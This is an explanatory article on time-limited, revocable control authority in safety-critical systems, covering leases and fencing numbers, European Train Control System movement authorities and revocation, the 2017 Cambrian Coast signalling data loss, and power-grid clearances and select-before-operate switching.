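# Limited and revocable control authority in safety-critical systems, and what it implies for automated decision systems

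## What it means to hold control for a limited time and place

Control authority is permission to command a particular machine or process. On railways, in power grids, on ships and in aircraft, that permission usually covers only certain equipment, a certain place or a certain period, and somebody can take it back. On a European main line, for example, a driver may take the train as far as a given point and must stop there unless further permission arrives. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023), published for the standard European train control system, calls this a movement authority and defines it as "permission for a train to run to a specific location".

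The train could physically pass the stopping point, since the track continues, the motors still pull and the driver knows how to drive, but it lacks the authority to do so. European law also distinguishes ability from permission. The European Union's *Directive 2007/59/EC* (2007) defines a train driver as a person "capable and authorised to drive trains". "Authorised" here refers to a standing qualification. According to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, a driver needs a licence and a certificate that is valid only for the lines and rolling stock it lists. A fully certified driver at a red signal still has no authority to move.

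Legal responsibility for harm is also a separate matter. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a recommendation from the German car industry's association, covers in detail how a central computer gives factory and warehouse robots permission to move, but expressly leaves open how operators, system integrators and manufacturers divide responsibility for planning, operation and safety. Who held control at the moment of an accident is only part of what determines who is liable.

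The remaining vocabulary applies to the train as follows.

| Term | Meaning | For the train |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | The party that gives control authority | The signalling centre |
| Holder | The person or automated system that receives it | The driver, or equipment driving in the driver's place |
| Scope | The limits of a grant: place, time, type of action and operating conditions | The track up to the stopping point, within a speed limit |
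| Revocation | Ending or shrinking a grant before it would have ended by itself | The centre cancels the permission or moves the stopping point closer |
| Handover | The transfer of control authority from one holder to another | A relief driver takes over |
| Exclusive control | At most one holder can command a given function at a time | Only one cab controls the motors |
| Interlock | A mechanism that blocks a command unless stated conditions are met | A signal cannot clear while the movable rails beyond it lie the wrong way |
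| Fallback state | The condition a machine enters when no valid authority remains | Standstill |

Exclusive control may cover only some of a machine's functions. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, part of the programming documentation for its walking robots, lists the arm, gripper and legs as parts that can be controlled separately. One program can control the legs while another controls the arm, but two programs can't control the same part at once.

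### Leases

A grantor can take back control by sending the holder a message, but it may get no reply if a radio link drops or a computer crashes. It then cannot tell whether the order failed to arrive, the confirmation was lost, or the holder has stopped working. A grantor that waits for confirmation may wait forever if the holder has failed, but one that proceeds without it may give control to a second holder while the first is still using it.

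*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) addresses this problem in computer file storage. Workstations kept local copies of files, and a central server had to prevent anyone from changing a file while a workstation was relying on its copy. An existing system, Andrew, in effect gave workstations permission to use their copies with no end date and relied on the server to notify them of changes. If a notice failed to get through, the server let the change proceed anyway. The workstation then kept using an outdated file until it next contacted the server. A routine check every ten minutes limited how long this could last.

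A lease is a grant that ends at a set time unless the grantor renews it. Suppose a workstation obtains a 10-second lease on a program file. Five seconds later, it can run its own copy without contacting the server. If somebody wants to install a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one of them is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to run out, which takes ten seconds at most, before installing the new version. The server doesn't need to reach that machine, because both can determine from their clocks when the lease has ended. The remaining term therefore limits both how long an unreachable holder can act under its grant and how long it can keep others waiting.

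Short terms add traffic because leases must be renewed, but Gray and Cheriton calculated from measurements of their own system that a 10-second term would leave the server handling only 4.5% more traffic than permanent grants would. Short terms also help when the grantor crashes and loses its records. It can wait for the longest term it ever granted to pass, when no old lease can still be running, and then start afresh.

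A lease doesn't have to be revocable before its end. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google system whose central server can extend a client's lease but never shorten it, so the server can end a lease only by declining to extend it. VDA's robot interface allows both expiry and revocation for certain zones of a building. The fleet computer can put an expiry time on a robot's permission to enter and can also send a revocation, but it must treat the permission as live until the robot confirms. The interface is stricter for ordinary routes. Because wireless messages are unreliable, the fleet computer cannot change a stretch it has already released and must assume that the robot has already driven it. A cancel command exists, but it carries the same warning about unreliability. A robot that loses contact drives to the end of the released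 stretch and stops, so its permission is limited by distance rather than time.

Leases depend on clocks. A grantor whose clock runs fast will give control away too early, and a holder whose clock runs slow will keep it too long. The opposite errors only waste time. Gray and Cheriton therefore made the holder's effective term shorter than the grantor's by the time the grant spends in transit and processing, plus an allowance for disagreement between the clocks.

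### Fencing numbers

A program can send commands after its lease has expired, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2016) explained in a critique of a locking method called Redlock. The program can freeze while it holds the lease, for instance while its software clears unused memory, which has occasionally taken minutes. If the lease ends during the freeze, the program resumes with no sign that time has passed and sends its next command. Checking the clock first does not prevent this, because the freeze can fall between the check and the command. A command sent before the lease ends can also arrive after it has ended. In one incident at the code-hosting company GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

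The remedy is to give each new grant a higher number than the one before. The holder attaches its number to every command, and the machine rejects any command with a number lower than the highest it has received. In Kleppmann's example, a first program receives number 33 and freezes, and its lease expires. A second program receives 34 and writes to a file. When the first program resumes and sends its own write, marked 33, the storage server rejects it. Burrows had described the same technique ten years earlier, as one extra integer in each message and one extra condition in the server that receives it.

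The machine that carries out the command has to make the check, but not every machine can. For servers that could not, Google's system waited up to a minute after losing contact with a lock's holder before letting anyone else take the lock, so that late messages could arrive first. Burrows called this method imperfect, and a message more than a minute late does still get through.

Boston Dynamics applies the numbering to a physical robot. The first figure in each lease number counts the times control has been granted, so a lease numbered 6, 1 outranks one numbered 5, 13. Later figures mark portions of control that the holder has passed to other software. If a program takes control of the robot from an operator's tablet, the tablet's next command carries an older number and the robot rejects it. Software can also take control from an active owner, but the documentation reserves that command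 for a human who knows what they are taking control from.

Numbering leaves some risk. A machine that compares each command only with the highest number it has seen will accept commands numbered 33 until it receives one numbered 34. This is harmless for a file, because the writes are still applied in the right order, but it may not be for a crane, since a holder whose lease has ended could still swing the load before the new holder's first command arrives. In Google's design, the receiving server can check the number against the lock service's own records, though it then needs a connection to them. Fencing numbers also act only on commands, so a vehicle that has accepted a valid order to drive will still be moving when the order's number goes out of date.

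### A worked example

Take a vehicle under remote control. The grantor gives a control station a 60-second lease, the vehicle needs 15 seconds to stop, and the clocks of the station and the grantor never differ by more than 1 second. The vehicle has to be at rest when the lease ends, so the station counts backwards from the end:

latest time to start stopping = 60 − 15 − 1 = 44 seconds after the grant

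If no renewal has arrived by then, the stop begins. If the station's clock is a full second behind, the stop begins at 45 seconds by the grantor's clock and the vehicle comes to rest at 60. The grantor may then assign control to someone else, even if it has received nothing from the station since the grant.

The station can therefore count on 44 seconds of normal driving, minus the time the grant takes to arrive. It has to request a renewal well before the limit. If it sends requests at 20 and 40 seconds, the first can be lost without interrupting normal driving, provided the answer to the second arrives within four seconds.

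If the station allows for clock error but not for stopping time, it starts to brake at 59 seconds by its own clock. That may be as late as 60 seconds by the grantor's clock, and the vehicle then stops at 75, 15 seconds after the grantor gave control away. Braking steadily from 10 metres per second, it travels 75 metres in that time, perhaps through space that the grantor has promised to another vehicle. Fencing numbers can make this worse, because once the new holder's first command arrives, the vehicle rejects everything from the old station, including an order to brake harder. This is a good reason to let the vehicle carry out the whole stop by itself once it has begun.

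Much depends on whether the 1-second bound holds. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much rarer than crashes and lost messages, and thought it reasonable to rely on clocks that stay roughly synchronized. Kleppmann argues that programmers can assume nothing about timing on ordinary servers, because clocks jump when somebody corrects them and any program may freeze at any point. Both positions are defensible, but for different machines. Kleppmann makes an exception for equipment with guaranteed reaction times, such as an airbag controller. Engineers can build a brake controller to that standard, but a remote-control program on an office server does not meet it. The 44-second countdown should therefore run in the vehicle, where it continues even if the station freezes.

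### Revocation time and fallback states

Revocation time is the time from the decision to revoke until the machine has reached its fallback state. A decision is itself a stretch of time, so the count starts when the grantor has the relevant facts and begins to weigh them. Four parts follow one another:

- deciding, until the grantor issues the order
- transmitting, until the order reaches the machine
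- reacting, until the machine or its driver begins to carry the order out
- stopping, until the machine is in its fallback state

Any period during which a fault goes unnoticed comes earlier and needs its own measure. ERA similarly uses one term for the time until a fault in signalling equipment is detected and another for the time from detection to a safe state.

Suppose the four parts take 5, 1, 2 and 15 seconds for the vehicle in the example, or 23 seconds in all. A faster radio could save at most one second, and a quicker decision could save up to five. The longest part depends on the brakes. If the order never arrives, the vehicle stops because its lease expires. In the worst case, the grantor renewed the lease just before issuing the order, and the vehicle comes to rest 60 seconds after that renewal, or 65 seconds after the grantor began to decide.

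The last two parts are harder to apply to real machines. When VDA's fleet computer cancels an order, a freely navigating robot must stop as soon as it can, but one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next suitable point. Some tasks, once begun, must finish before the robot can report the cancellation complete. ERA also warns that a train may still be moving when its on-board equipment reports "standstill", because the criteria for standstill are not uniform.

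A machine can also enter its fallback state without a command, after losing contact for a set period, and the length of that period determines how much protection this gives. In an example from Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service*, the robot records the loss of contact after 10 seconds, starts back along its route after 15, cuts motor power after 25 and switches itself off after 60. Customers set the timers, and some permitted settings give very little protection. Under Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, the motors keep power only while designated programs check in regularly, but the interval for the main check-in can be as long as 65,530 seconds, more than 18 hours.

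Stopping is a sensible fallback for a train, because it can stand on its track while the signalling keeps other trains away. In the European system, the emergency brake comes on even when the on-board control equipment loses power. A walking robot needs its motors to stay upright, so the Boston Dynamics emergency stop has two levels. One cuts power at once, and in the other the robot first tries to halt and sit down. An airliner cannot stop in flight, and a ship that shuts down its engines in a busy strait keeps moving with less ability to steer. Such machines need a fallback that keeps them operating, such as holding a heading or flying to a landing site, and a person or an automated system must have the authority to carry it out.

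## Trains: movement authorities under the European Train Control System

The European Train Control System (ETCS) sends drivers permission to move as an electronic message, so a line can run without coloured signals beside the track. In Level 2, its main radio-based form, a control-centre computer called the radio block centre issues a movement authority to each train. An onboard computer applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or too far. The signaller and the radio block centre share the role of grantor.

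### How a train obtains its authority

The usual sequence has five steps:

1. The signaller, or a program that follows the timetable, requests a route.
2. The interlocking, a separate safety computer, compares the request with other trains' routes and the state of the track. It then moves the points (the movable rails at a junction) and locks them.
3. The radio block centre turns the route into a movement authority, which contains an end point, the speed limits on the way there and the gradients.
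4. The train receives the authority by radio, and a screen in the cab shows the driver the permitted speed.
5. As the train advances, the control centre releases the track behind it for other trains.

In *Overall ETCS* (2024), the ERTMS Users Group, an association of railway infrastructure managers, advises that before the radio block centre issues an authority for normal running, it should make its own checks that no other train, in either direction, still holds an authority for the same track and that nothing occupies the track. It can't always check that the track is unoccupied before issuing an "on sight" authority, because information from the track detectors may be missing. Under an "on sight" authority, the driver must look for obstacles and go slowly enough to stop short of them.

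A train normally requests more track well before it reaches the end of its authority. The lead time has to cover radio messages in both directions, route setting by the interlocking, and processing at both ends. If the lead time is too short, the driver sees the braking point coming and starts to slow down.

A lost request for a movement authority can leave a train standing. On-board equipment counts a message as sent even if the connection failed at that moment, and one available setting switches off repeat requests. If a train arrives from another line with that setting, and the new radio block centre waits for a request before granting an authority, the train and the centre wait for each other. The Users Group recommends that the radio block centre send its own request settings as soon as a train connects.

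Designers are now separating the reservation of track from the message to the train. In *Traffic CS Technical Design Decisions* (2026), Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, calls the reservation a permission and the message an authorisation. One program follows the timetable and proposes a movement. Another checks the proposal against safety rules and either grants it or rejects it with a reason. After a rejection, the train keeps any permission it already had. Two trains' permissions can't cover the same stretch of track, even if the trains are going the same way. If the message doesn't reach the train, the permission stands and no other train can use the track.

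With this division, a fault in the planning program should cause delays rather than collisions, as long as the checking program is sound. The document is a draft dated 11 May 2026. One reviewer withheld approval of its opening chapter, objecting that the text had grown into part of a specification and that there had been too little time to review it.

### Position reports and the end of authority

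A train measures how far it has travelled since it passed a balise, a radio beacon fixed between the rails, and reports that distance to the radio block centre. The measurement drifts, so the report includes a margin of error, and the radio block centre has to allow for the front of the train being at the far end of that margin. On-board equipment may report the distance to the nearest 10 centimetres, 1 metre or 10 metres. The Users Group describes a fault in which the train and the radio block centre round differently and the train then rejects its authority.

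A wagon may come loose and block the track behind a train, so the position of the train's front does not show that this track is clear. On most lines, equipment in the track checks whether each section is clear. Axle counters, for example, count the wheels that enter and leave a section.

The on-board computer uses the authority, the gradients and the train's braking performance to calculate, for each point, the highest speed at which the train can still stop in time. The driver sees this limit fall as the train approaches the end of its authority, and the computer brakes if the train exceeds it. A train that passes the end of its authority "trips", which means that the emergency brakes come on and nobody can release them until the train has stopped.

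If the computer strictly enforced the end of a train's movement authority, it would stop some trains short of where they need to be, because it has to allow for error in its estimate of the train's position. ETCS therefore lets a train approach the end of its authority at a low "release speed", and the computer trips the train only if it passes the end. According to the Users Group, railways commonly allow a release speed of no more than 40 km/h, or 20 km/h if the place they need to protect is less than 100 metres beyond the end.

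A train can overrun at these speeds, so the interlocking may keep a further stretch of track, the overlap, empty until the train has stopped. Both the interlocking and the train can time how long the overlap lasts. The Users Group recommends that the interlocking's timer not run out before the train's, because the train would then be relying on track that the interlocking had already released. Gray and Cheriton followed the same rule when they made the holder's lease end before the grantor's.

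### Section timers and radio contact

Part of an authority can also expire. ERA's glossary entry *Section timer* describes a clock attached to one section of the authority. When the clock reaches a preset value, the train may no longer use that section, and its authority becomes shorter.

Another timer supervises radio contact. It restarts whenever the train receives a message, and if it runs out, the train brakes or trips. If a signaller cancels a route while the radio is down, the train may not begin to react until the timer expires, and the interlocking has to allow for this delay.

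Any message restarts the timer, so a routine message can keep a train running after an order to stop has been lost. The Users Group therefore recommends that after sending an emergency message or a shortened authority, the radio block centre should send no routine messages until the train has acknowledged it. If the order never arrives, the timer eventually runs out and the train stops. If the timer is very short, however, the train may brake before the driver's display has shown any loss of connection.

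### Track held by a silent train

After the silent train stops, the control centre still has to work out which track it might be on. The ERTMS Users Group addressed this with a design it first called Hybrid Level 3 and renamed Hybrid Train Detection in 2022. The current version is *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (2026).

The design divides a long section of track, which may have axle counters only at its ends, into several virtual sub-sections. Trains that can confirm they are complete report which sub-sections they have left, so other trains can follow more closely without extra equipment in the track. Each sub-section has one of four states:

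- free: the control centre is certain that no train is there
- occupied: a train has reported from there, and nothing can be hidden behind it
- ambiguous: a train has reported from there, but another vehicle may be behind it
- unknown: no train has reported from there, but one may be present

For the purpose of authorising another train, the control centre can treat everything except "free" as occupied.

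Under the general ETCS rules, a radio session counts as lost after 5 minutes without a message. A train at 160 km/h would cover more than 13 km in that time if nothing stopped it. The Users Group therefore adds a "mute timer" and suggests setting it to at least 22 seconds, so that a brief radio fault has time to clear. The same train covers nearly 1 km in 22 seconds.

When the mute timer expires, the system immediately marks the sub-sections under the train as unknown. It does the same for the track ahead that the train had authority to use, up to the next train, wherever the detectors show the section as occupied. If the silent train then moves into another section within its authority, the detectors there register it, and the system also marks the sub-sections it could have reached as unknown.

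A longer timer covers movements the authority never allowed, such as when the brakes leak off or staff move the train under verbal orders. The Users Group considers 5 to 15 minutes practical, though a railway that controls the risk in another way may set the timer to several hours or switch it off. When the timer expires, the unknown state spreads in both directions. The spread stops at a section the detectors show to be empty, at a train in contact, or at track that is in another detector section and belongs to another train's authority.

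A following train may already have a movement authority for track whose status has just become unknown. The design lets each railway decide whether to shorten that authority.

If the silent train reconnects within the same session and reports that it is complete and has not changed length, and if no other vehicle could have come in behind it, the track it occupies returns to "occupied" and the track behind it becomes free. The track ahead also becomes free if the train's original authority is still valid or the control centre can issue it again. Otherwise, the unknown track stays blocked until the whole section empties or another train "sweeps" it by driving through at low speed on sight. Some detectors also show a section as occupied when a rail has broken, and a sweep would mark the sub-sections free despite the break. The Users Group leaves it to infrastructure managers to find a safeguard.

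Unlike a computer file whose lease has expired, a train that has lost its authority still occupies the track. The mute timer therefore takes track out of use, and the control centre needs new evidence from the train, the detectors or a sweep before it can return the track to use. The detectors also help after a computer crash, because without them a restarted control centre would have no information about the trains in its area, and somebody would have to sweep all of it.

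### Ways to take an authority back

Under ETCS, a control centre can stop a train or shorten its authority in five ways.

| Order | What the train does | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative shortening | Accepts a nearer end point only if it can stop there, and otherwise keeps the old one | Rerouting, or holding a train outside a tunnel if it can still stop |
| Ordinary shortening | Takes the nearer end point, brakes if necessary, and trips if it passes that point | Cancelled route, or an obstacle further along |
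| Conditional emergency stop | Stops at a given place, unless it has already passed it | Checking which train has entered a section |
| Unconditional emergency stop | Trips at once and can't move until the control centre lifts the order | Danger in the section the train is already in, or no answer to a conditional stop |
| Speed restriction of 0 km/h | Brakes to a standstill but keeps its authority | People or animals on the line, or an overheated axle |

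In cooperative shortening, the train confirms that it will not use the track, so the control centre can release it without waiting for a timer.

The conditional stop can help find a hidden train. If a detector unexpectedly shows a section as occupied, the radio block centre can order the approaching train to stop at the entrance. A train that accepts the order has not yet reached the section, so something else must have triggered the detector. A train that has already passed the stopping place rejects the order and keeps its old end of authority, so the conditional stop is a poor choice when the train must stop wherever it is.

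Even the unconditional stop can fail, because on-board equipment rejects it in some circumstances if the message doesn't use a known balise as its reference point. The Users Group therefore advises against sending it without one. A speed restriction of 0 km/h makes it easier to restart the train afterwards, but it has to cover enough track, because a train that brakes too late and slides past the far end is free to drive on.

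### How far a revoked train still travels

If a train keeps its speed during a delay and then brakes at a constant rate, it covers

distance = v·t + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay and a the rate of braking. At 160 km/h, or 44.44 metres per second, with a delay of 10 seconds and braking at 0.6 m/s²:

44.44 × 10 + 44.44² / (2 × 0.6) ≈ 444 m + 1,646 m ≈ 2.1 km

The train stops 84 seconds after the delay began. Cutting the delay to 5 seconds would shorten the total distance by 222 metres, or roughly a tenth. Halving the speed would reduce the total to about 634 metres, because the braking distance would fall to a quarter.

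On these figures, the train would have to reject a cooperative shortening to a point 1 km ahead, but could accept one to a point 3 km ahead. If the danger is 1 km away, no form of revocation can stop the train in time at this rate of braking. An emergency order may make the train brake harder, and will at least reduce the speed of a collision.

### Drafts for signallers in an emergency

A signaller who has just heard about a landslide has little time to choose among five kinds of order. Europe's Rail is drafting two common procedures, one for danger to a single train and one for danger across an area. Both drafts date from April 2026 and neither is final. The one on areas carries a notice that it reflects an interim state of the discussion.

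Europe's Rail's draft *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* covers shortening a single train's movement authority (MA). It calls for as few revocation commands as possible, to avoid mistakes. The signaller chooses a stopping point on the screen, anywhere between the front of the train and the current end of its authority, and the control system moves the end of the authority there. The point doesn't have to be at a marker board. The train should preferably not trip, and it should not stop somewhere unsuitable. But if the chosen point is too close, the emergency brakes may come on and the train may trip.

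Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) proposes an emergency area for restricting several trains at once. The signaller draws a border on the screen, or selects neighbouring track sections, and activates the area with a target speed. The default is 0 km/h, but the signaller may choose a low speed instead. The control centre then sends new limits to every connected train in or near the area, with a text message for the driver to acknowledge. The driver is expected to brake first, and the on-board computer intervenes if the driver is too slow. Emergency exclusion zones for driverless cars must also deal with vehicles that are already inside.

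Trains inside the area should slow down or stop without tripping. Europe's Rail gives several reasons:

- A trip takes all control away from the driver, who may need to avoid stopping in an unsuitable place.
- Emergency braking wears the brakes and can damage heavy freight trains.
- Tripped trains take more time and effort to restart.
- The area is usually larger than the actual danger, so most of the trains in it may never come near the danger.

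It concludes that tripping would not significantly improve safety. This is plausible for most trains in a large area, but less so for the train closest to the danger, which may need the shortest possible stop. For that train, the signaller would still need the single-train procedure or an unconditional emergency stop.

Safety reviewers had a more basic objection, that drawing an area takes time. They asked whether signallers could use areas prepared in advance, which would also reduce mistakes. The braking example supports their objection. If drawing the border takes 30 seconds, a train at 160 km/h travels another 1.3 km before anybody sends it an order. Europe's Rail allows predefined areas where a quick reaction is desirable, so the two sides may not disagree much.

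The reviewers also asked what happens if radio interference prevents a train from confirming its new limit, and how a signaller can identify trains that are running without an authority. The control centre may have no radio link to such trains, so the signaller must contact each driver individually.

Another objection was that slowing trains in an area duplicates the existing function for temporary restrictions. In its broader design, Europe's Rail distinguishes a "request" for a restriction from a "demand". A request succeeds only if no train already has a permission that conflicts with it. A demand takes effect immediately, blocks any new permission that would violate it, and changes existing ones to comply, by emergency stop if necessary. The system reports the restriction as "partially activated" until no conflicts remain, then as "fully activated". Signallers can therefore distinguish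 an order that has been given from one that has been fully carried out. The emergency-area draft would benefit from the same distinction.

### The Cambrian Coast line, 2017

On 20 October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran with movement authorities that lacked some of their speed limits. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Rail Accident Investigation Branch, 2019) explains how this happened.

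It began shortly after 23:00 the previous evening, when equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of an authority that the train had already released and that was now assigned to another train. To avoid giving two trains the same track, the programmers had designed the radio block centre to restart when it detected such a conflict, because a controlled restart was safer than an unpredictable response. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. This time, three trains waited, and normal working resumed at about 23:19.

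Seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train. The radio block centre kept these restrictions in memory that was erased by a restart, and relied on a separate server to send them again. That night the server did not resend them, probably because its database had become corrupted. Staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while trying to restore the service, so RAIB could not confirm the cause.

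The designers had included a safeguard against faulty uploads. After each restart, signallers had to compare the restrictions on a screen with a printed list before they allowed trains to run. But the same part of the server's software sent the restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen. When it failed, the screen still showed the restrictions from before the restart, all marked with green flags, and the button for resuming the service became active. A signaller who made the comparison correctly would have found nothing wrong. An error message appeared on another terminal, in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

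Three trains passed over the line the next morning, and their drivers reported no problems. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a display fault. No accident resulted, but someone at a crossing who can see a fixed length of track gets only three-eighths as much warning time from a train at 80 km/h as from one at 30 km/h.

All four trains were under authorities with a proper end point, and their on-board computers enforced the limits they received. The computers could not detect a missing restriction, because an authority that omits one looks the same as an authority for a line that has none. Drivers had a way to detect an omission, since the rule book required them to read weekly notices of restrictions and report any that the display left out. RAIB made no formal recommendation about this check, partly because ETCS is supposed to enforce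 temporary limits without relying on drivers' memories. It also thought that drivers' trust in the display may override what they remember from the notices.

The specification required the highest of four safety levels for the supervision of speed. The server met only the second level, and the signallers' check was meant to compensate for the shortfall. For the check to work, the screen needed a data path independent of the one that loaded the restrictions. No written requirement specified such a path, and neither the hazard analysis nor the tests uncovered the omission.

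The safety case also relied on documents from a French high-speed line whose design was still changing. The supplier later altered that line's radio block centre so that it kept its restrictions after a restart. The supplier could have made the same change in Wales, but thought this unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

Temporary restrictions normally last no more than six months, but these dated from between 2014 and 2016. Network Rail, which runs the infrastructure, had kept them temporary because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings where it could. The radio block centre stored permanent limits in non-volatile memory, so these restrictions would have survived the restart if they had been made permanent.

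After the incident, staff at first entered every restriction by hand and sent out a test train after each restart. Later, they restarted the system a second time each time and verified the upload with a separate data logger. RAIB also recommended a technical solution so that signallers would not need to verify automatic uploads. Stewart (2024), writing for the British rail regulator ORR, listed that recommendation as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident.

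For future systems, Europe's Rail requires that every restriction be active again after a restart, whether the restart was planned or followed a crash. This addresses the problem of volatile memory, but somebody will still have to confirm that the restrictions are back. The Cambrian case suggests that confirmation should not come from the software that restored them.

### When a computer drives the train

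Automatic train operation gives a computer control of the motors and the normal brakes. In its operational requirements, ERA (2024) lists "Operate Train" and "Ensure safe movement of trains" as separate principles, and ETCS also keeps these functions separate on board. The driving computer holds the movement authority in place of the driver, but that authority is no broader than the driver's. The radio block centre still issues it, the same timers apply, and the ETCS computer still brakes if the train exceeds its limits. A badly programmed driving computer could waste energy or miss a platform, but it should not be able to take the train beyond its authority at speed.

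Automation may shorten the reaction to a revocation, but it does not shorten the braking distance. In the example at 160 km/h, a train that responded instantly would still need more than 1.6 km to stop. Automatic operation can also require more accurate location data, the Users Group warns, because surveyors generally locate equipment along the track only to within a metre.

Automation changes more when something goes wrong. Under the current rules and drafts, a driver acknowledges text messages, proceeds on sight when the detectors fail, and takes verbal orders when there is no movement authority. A driver who stays in the cab to supervise can still do all this. A train with nobody aboard needs other equipment or a remote operator for these tasks, or must wait for someone to arrive.

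The Cambrian incident shows that automating driving could also remove the check provided by drivers' memory of speed restrictions. A driving computer that took its speed limits from the faulty authority would also have passed the crossing at 80 km/h, and every later train would have done the same until someone outside the system noticed. If the computer also received the restrictions separately, it could compare the two sets and report a mismatch more reliably than drivers working from memory. Designers would have to provide a separate source deliberately, because a second copy from the same server would have the same gap.

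Automation can also take over part of the grantor's work, and a draft from Europe's Rail proposes a way to take that work back. In the draft, the program that follows the timetable normally requests movements and changes to the points. A signaller can restrict an area to manual operation, which excludes automatic requests, or hand it over to local staff, which excludes all remote requests. Another setting makes the system reject all routine requests for the area and accept only safety-critical demands.

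## Power grids: selecting, locking and tagging a switch before operating it

A circuit breaker, the heavy switch that connects a power line to the grid, moves in a fraction of a second. The main danger is that somebody closes it while people are working on the line, so during maintenance grid companies use locks, tags and a strict procedure to prevent the control room from operating it. The rest of the time, electronic checks determine which operator or program may command it.

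### One breaker through a maintenance job

Suppose a crew has to replace a cracked insulator on a line that gets its power through one breaker. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool*, a guide from the US workplace safety regulator, sets out the steps for a line under the charge of a control-room "system operator":

1. The crew member in charge formally asks the system operator to de-energise the line.
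2. A qualified person identifies every source that could feed the line, including any that could feed it backwards from the far end. The resulting list of switches, in the right sequence, is the switching order. The operator has staff open the switches, disable them and tag them.
3. Field staff lock any open switch that outsiders could reach, or remove its handle.
4. The operator disables and tags equipment that acts by itself, such as reclosers, which restore power automatically after a fault. Remote-controlled switches go to local control and also get a tag.
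5. The operator notifies the crew member in charge, and the crew tests the line for voltage.
6. The crew connects the line to earth.

Until all six steps are complete, the crew must treat the line as live.

Operators give many of the instructions by radio. In a read-back, the field worker repeats the instruction and moves the switch only after the operator confirms or corrects it. Without this, a worker who mishears one number could open the wrong breaker and leave the intended one closed.

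A tag is only a warning, so it depends on people obeying it, while a lock physically stops anyone from moving the switch by hand. If both fail and someone closes a breaker by mistake, the earth connection protects the crew by creating a short circuit, which makes protective equipment open the breaker again.

The crew now has a clearance, which is permission to work on the line as dead. Under the US safety rule reproduced by FindLaw, only the employee in charge who requested the clearance may release it, unless the employer transfers that responsibility to someone else. Before releasing it, the employee in charge tells every worker that the clearance is about to end, makes sure they are all clear of the line, and has the earth connections removed. Nobody may remove a tag until the clearance is released, and the operator can close the breaker only after that.

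The control room is not allowed to override the clearance, because its screens show voltages and switch positions but not whether somebody is still up the pole. An operator with thousands of customers waiting for power also has a strong incentive to assume that the work is finished.

Unlike a lease, a clearance has no expiry time. If it expired after four hours, the operator could restore power while a crew with a broken radio was still on the line. Under the actual rule, the line stays de-energized if the operator hears nothing from the crew. The drawback is that a crew leader who goes home without releasing the clearance keeps the line out of service until the employer transfers the responsibility to someone else. Railways accept a similar drawback when they block the track around a train that is not communicating.

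Two crews on the same line create a further risk, since one may finish while the other is still working. Oregon's rule, in Public.Law's *OAR 437-002-2312*, lets them either work as one crew under a single employee in charge or each follow the whole procedure independently. If they work independently and the line has no system operator, each crew needs its own tags and must coordinate with the other before restoring power.

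### Select before operate

When nobody is working on the line, an operator in a distant control centre, another in the substation, and programs in either place may all try to operate the breaker. IEC 61850, the international standard for communication in substations, calls each operator's console and each program a client. Clients send commands to a relay, a small computer that controls the breaker.

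The standard offers a method called select-before-operate:

1. The client selects the breaker and states the position it wants.
2. If its checks succeed, the relay reserves the breaker for that client.
3. The client sends an "operate" command with the same details.
4. The relay moves the breaker and reports whether it reached the new position.

A client that selects a switch reserves it only briefly. According to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 control model*, part of the documentation for a control-room software package, the reservation ends when the command finishes or a timer runs out. VDE FNN's *IEC 61850 from the user perspective* (2012), a guideline written mainly by German and Austrian grid companies, recommends selecting switchgear before operating it. In its sample settings, the client has 20 seconds after selection to send a command, and the breaker then has 1.5 seconds to move. A simpler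 method, direct control, has no selection step and, according to the WinCC OA documentation, can't prevent conflicts when several clients send commands simultaneously.

*IEC 61850 Edition 2 server conformance test of SEL-851* (Pourebrahim, 2023) reports how the testing company DNV checked one commercial relay against the standard. In the test for competing clients, the first client selected a switch. The second then tried to select it, operate it and cancel the first client's selection. The relay passed the test, which required it to reject the first attempt with the reason "object-already-selected" and the other two with "locked-by-other-client", and then to process the first client's command as normal.

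Other tests covered how a reservation ends. If the selecting client disconnects, the relay must free the switch. If the timer runs out, the relay also frees the switch but sends no message, so the client must track the time itself. If a client selects one action and then requests another, the relay rejects the request and the client loses its reservation. Once the switch has started to move, the relay rejects a cancel command because the earlier command is already being executed.

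The relay may also check an interlock. In VDE FNN's example, a client tries to select a disconnector, a switch that isolates part of the circuit, to close it while the earthing switch beside it is still closed. Closing both would connect live equipment to earth, so the relay rejects the selection with the reason "blocked-by-interlocking" and the client never sends the operate command. The guideline's model sequence also has a "1-of-n" reservation, with which the substation's central interlocking logic allows only one switch to move at a time. This guards against conflicts that reserving a single switch would not prevent, such as two operators moving neighbouring switches into a dangerous combination.

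A certificate doesn't guarantee that a relay performs all these checks. The DNV test catalogue includes an interlocking test, but that test is not on the list of those this relay passed. A grid company that relies on interlocking has to test it in its own substation, with its own switches.

### Local and remote control

A reservation determines which client goes first among those that a separate setting allows to try. *Benefits of Implementing Control Authority in Substation Automation Systems* (Corna and Oliveira, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the relay accepts network commands from one level at a time. A "bay" is the equipment for one circuit within the substation.

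| Setting | Network commands the relay accepts | Origin code: operator | Origin code: program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key at the breaker turned to local | None | – | – |
| Bay | From the circuit's own controls | 1 | 4 |
| Station | From the substation control room | 2 | 5 |
| Remote | From the control centre | 3 | 6 |

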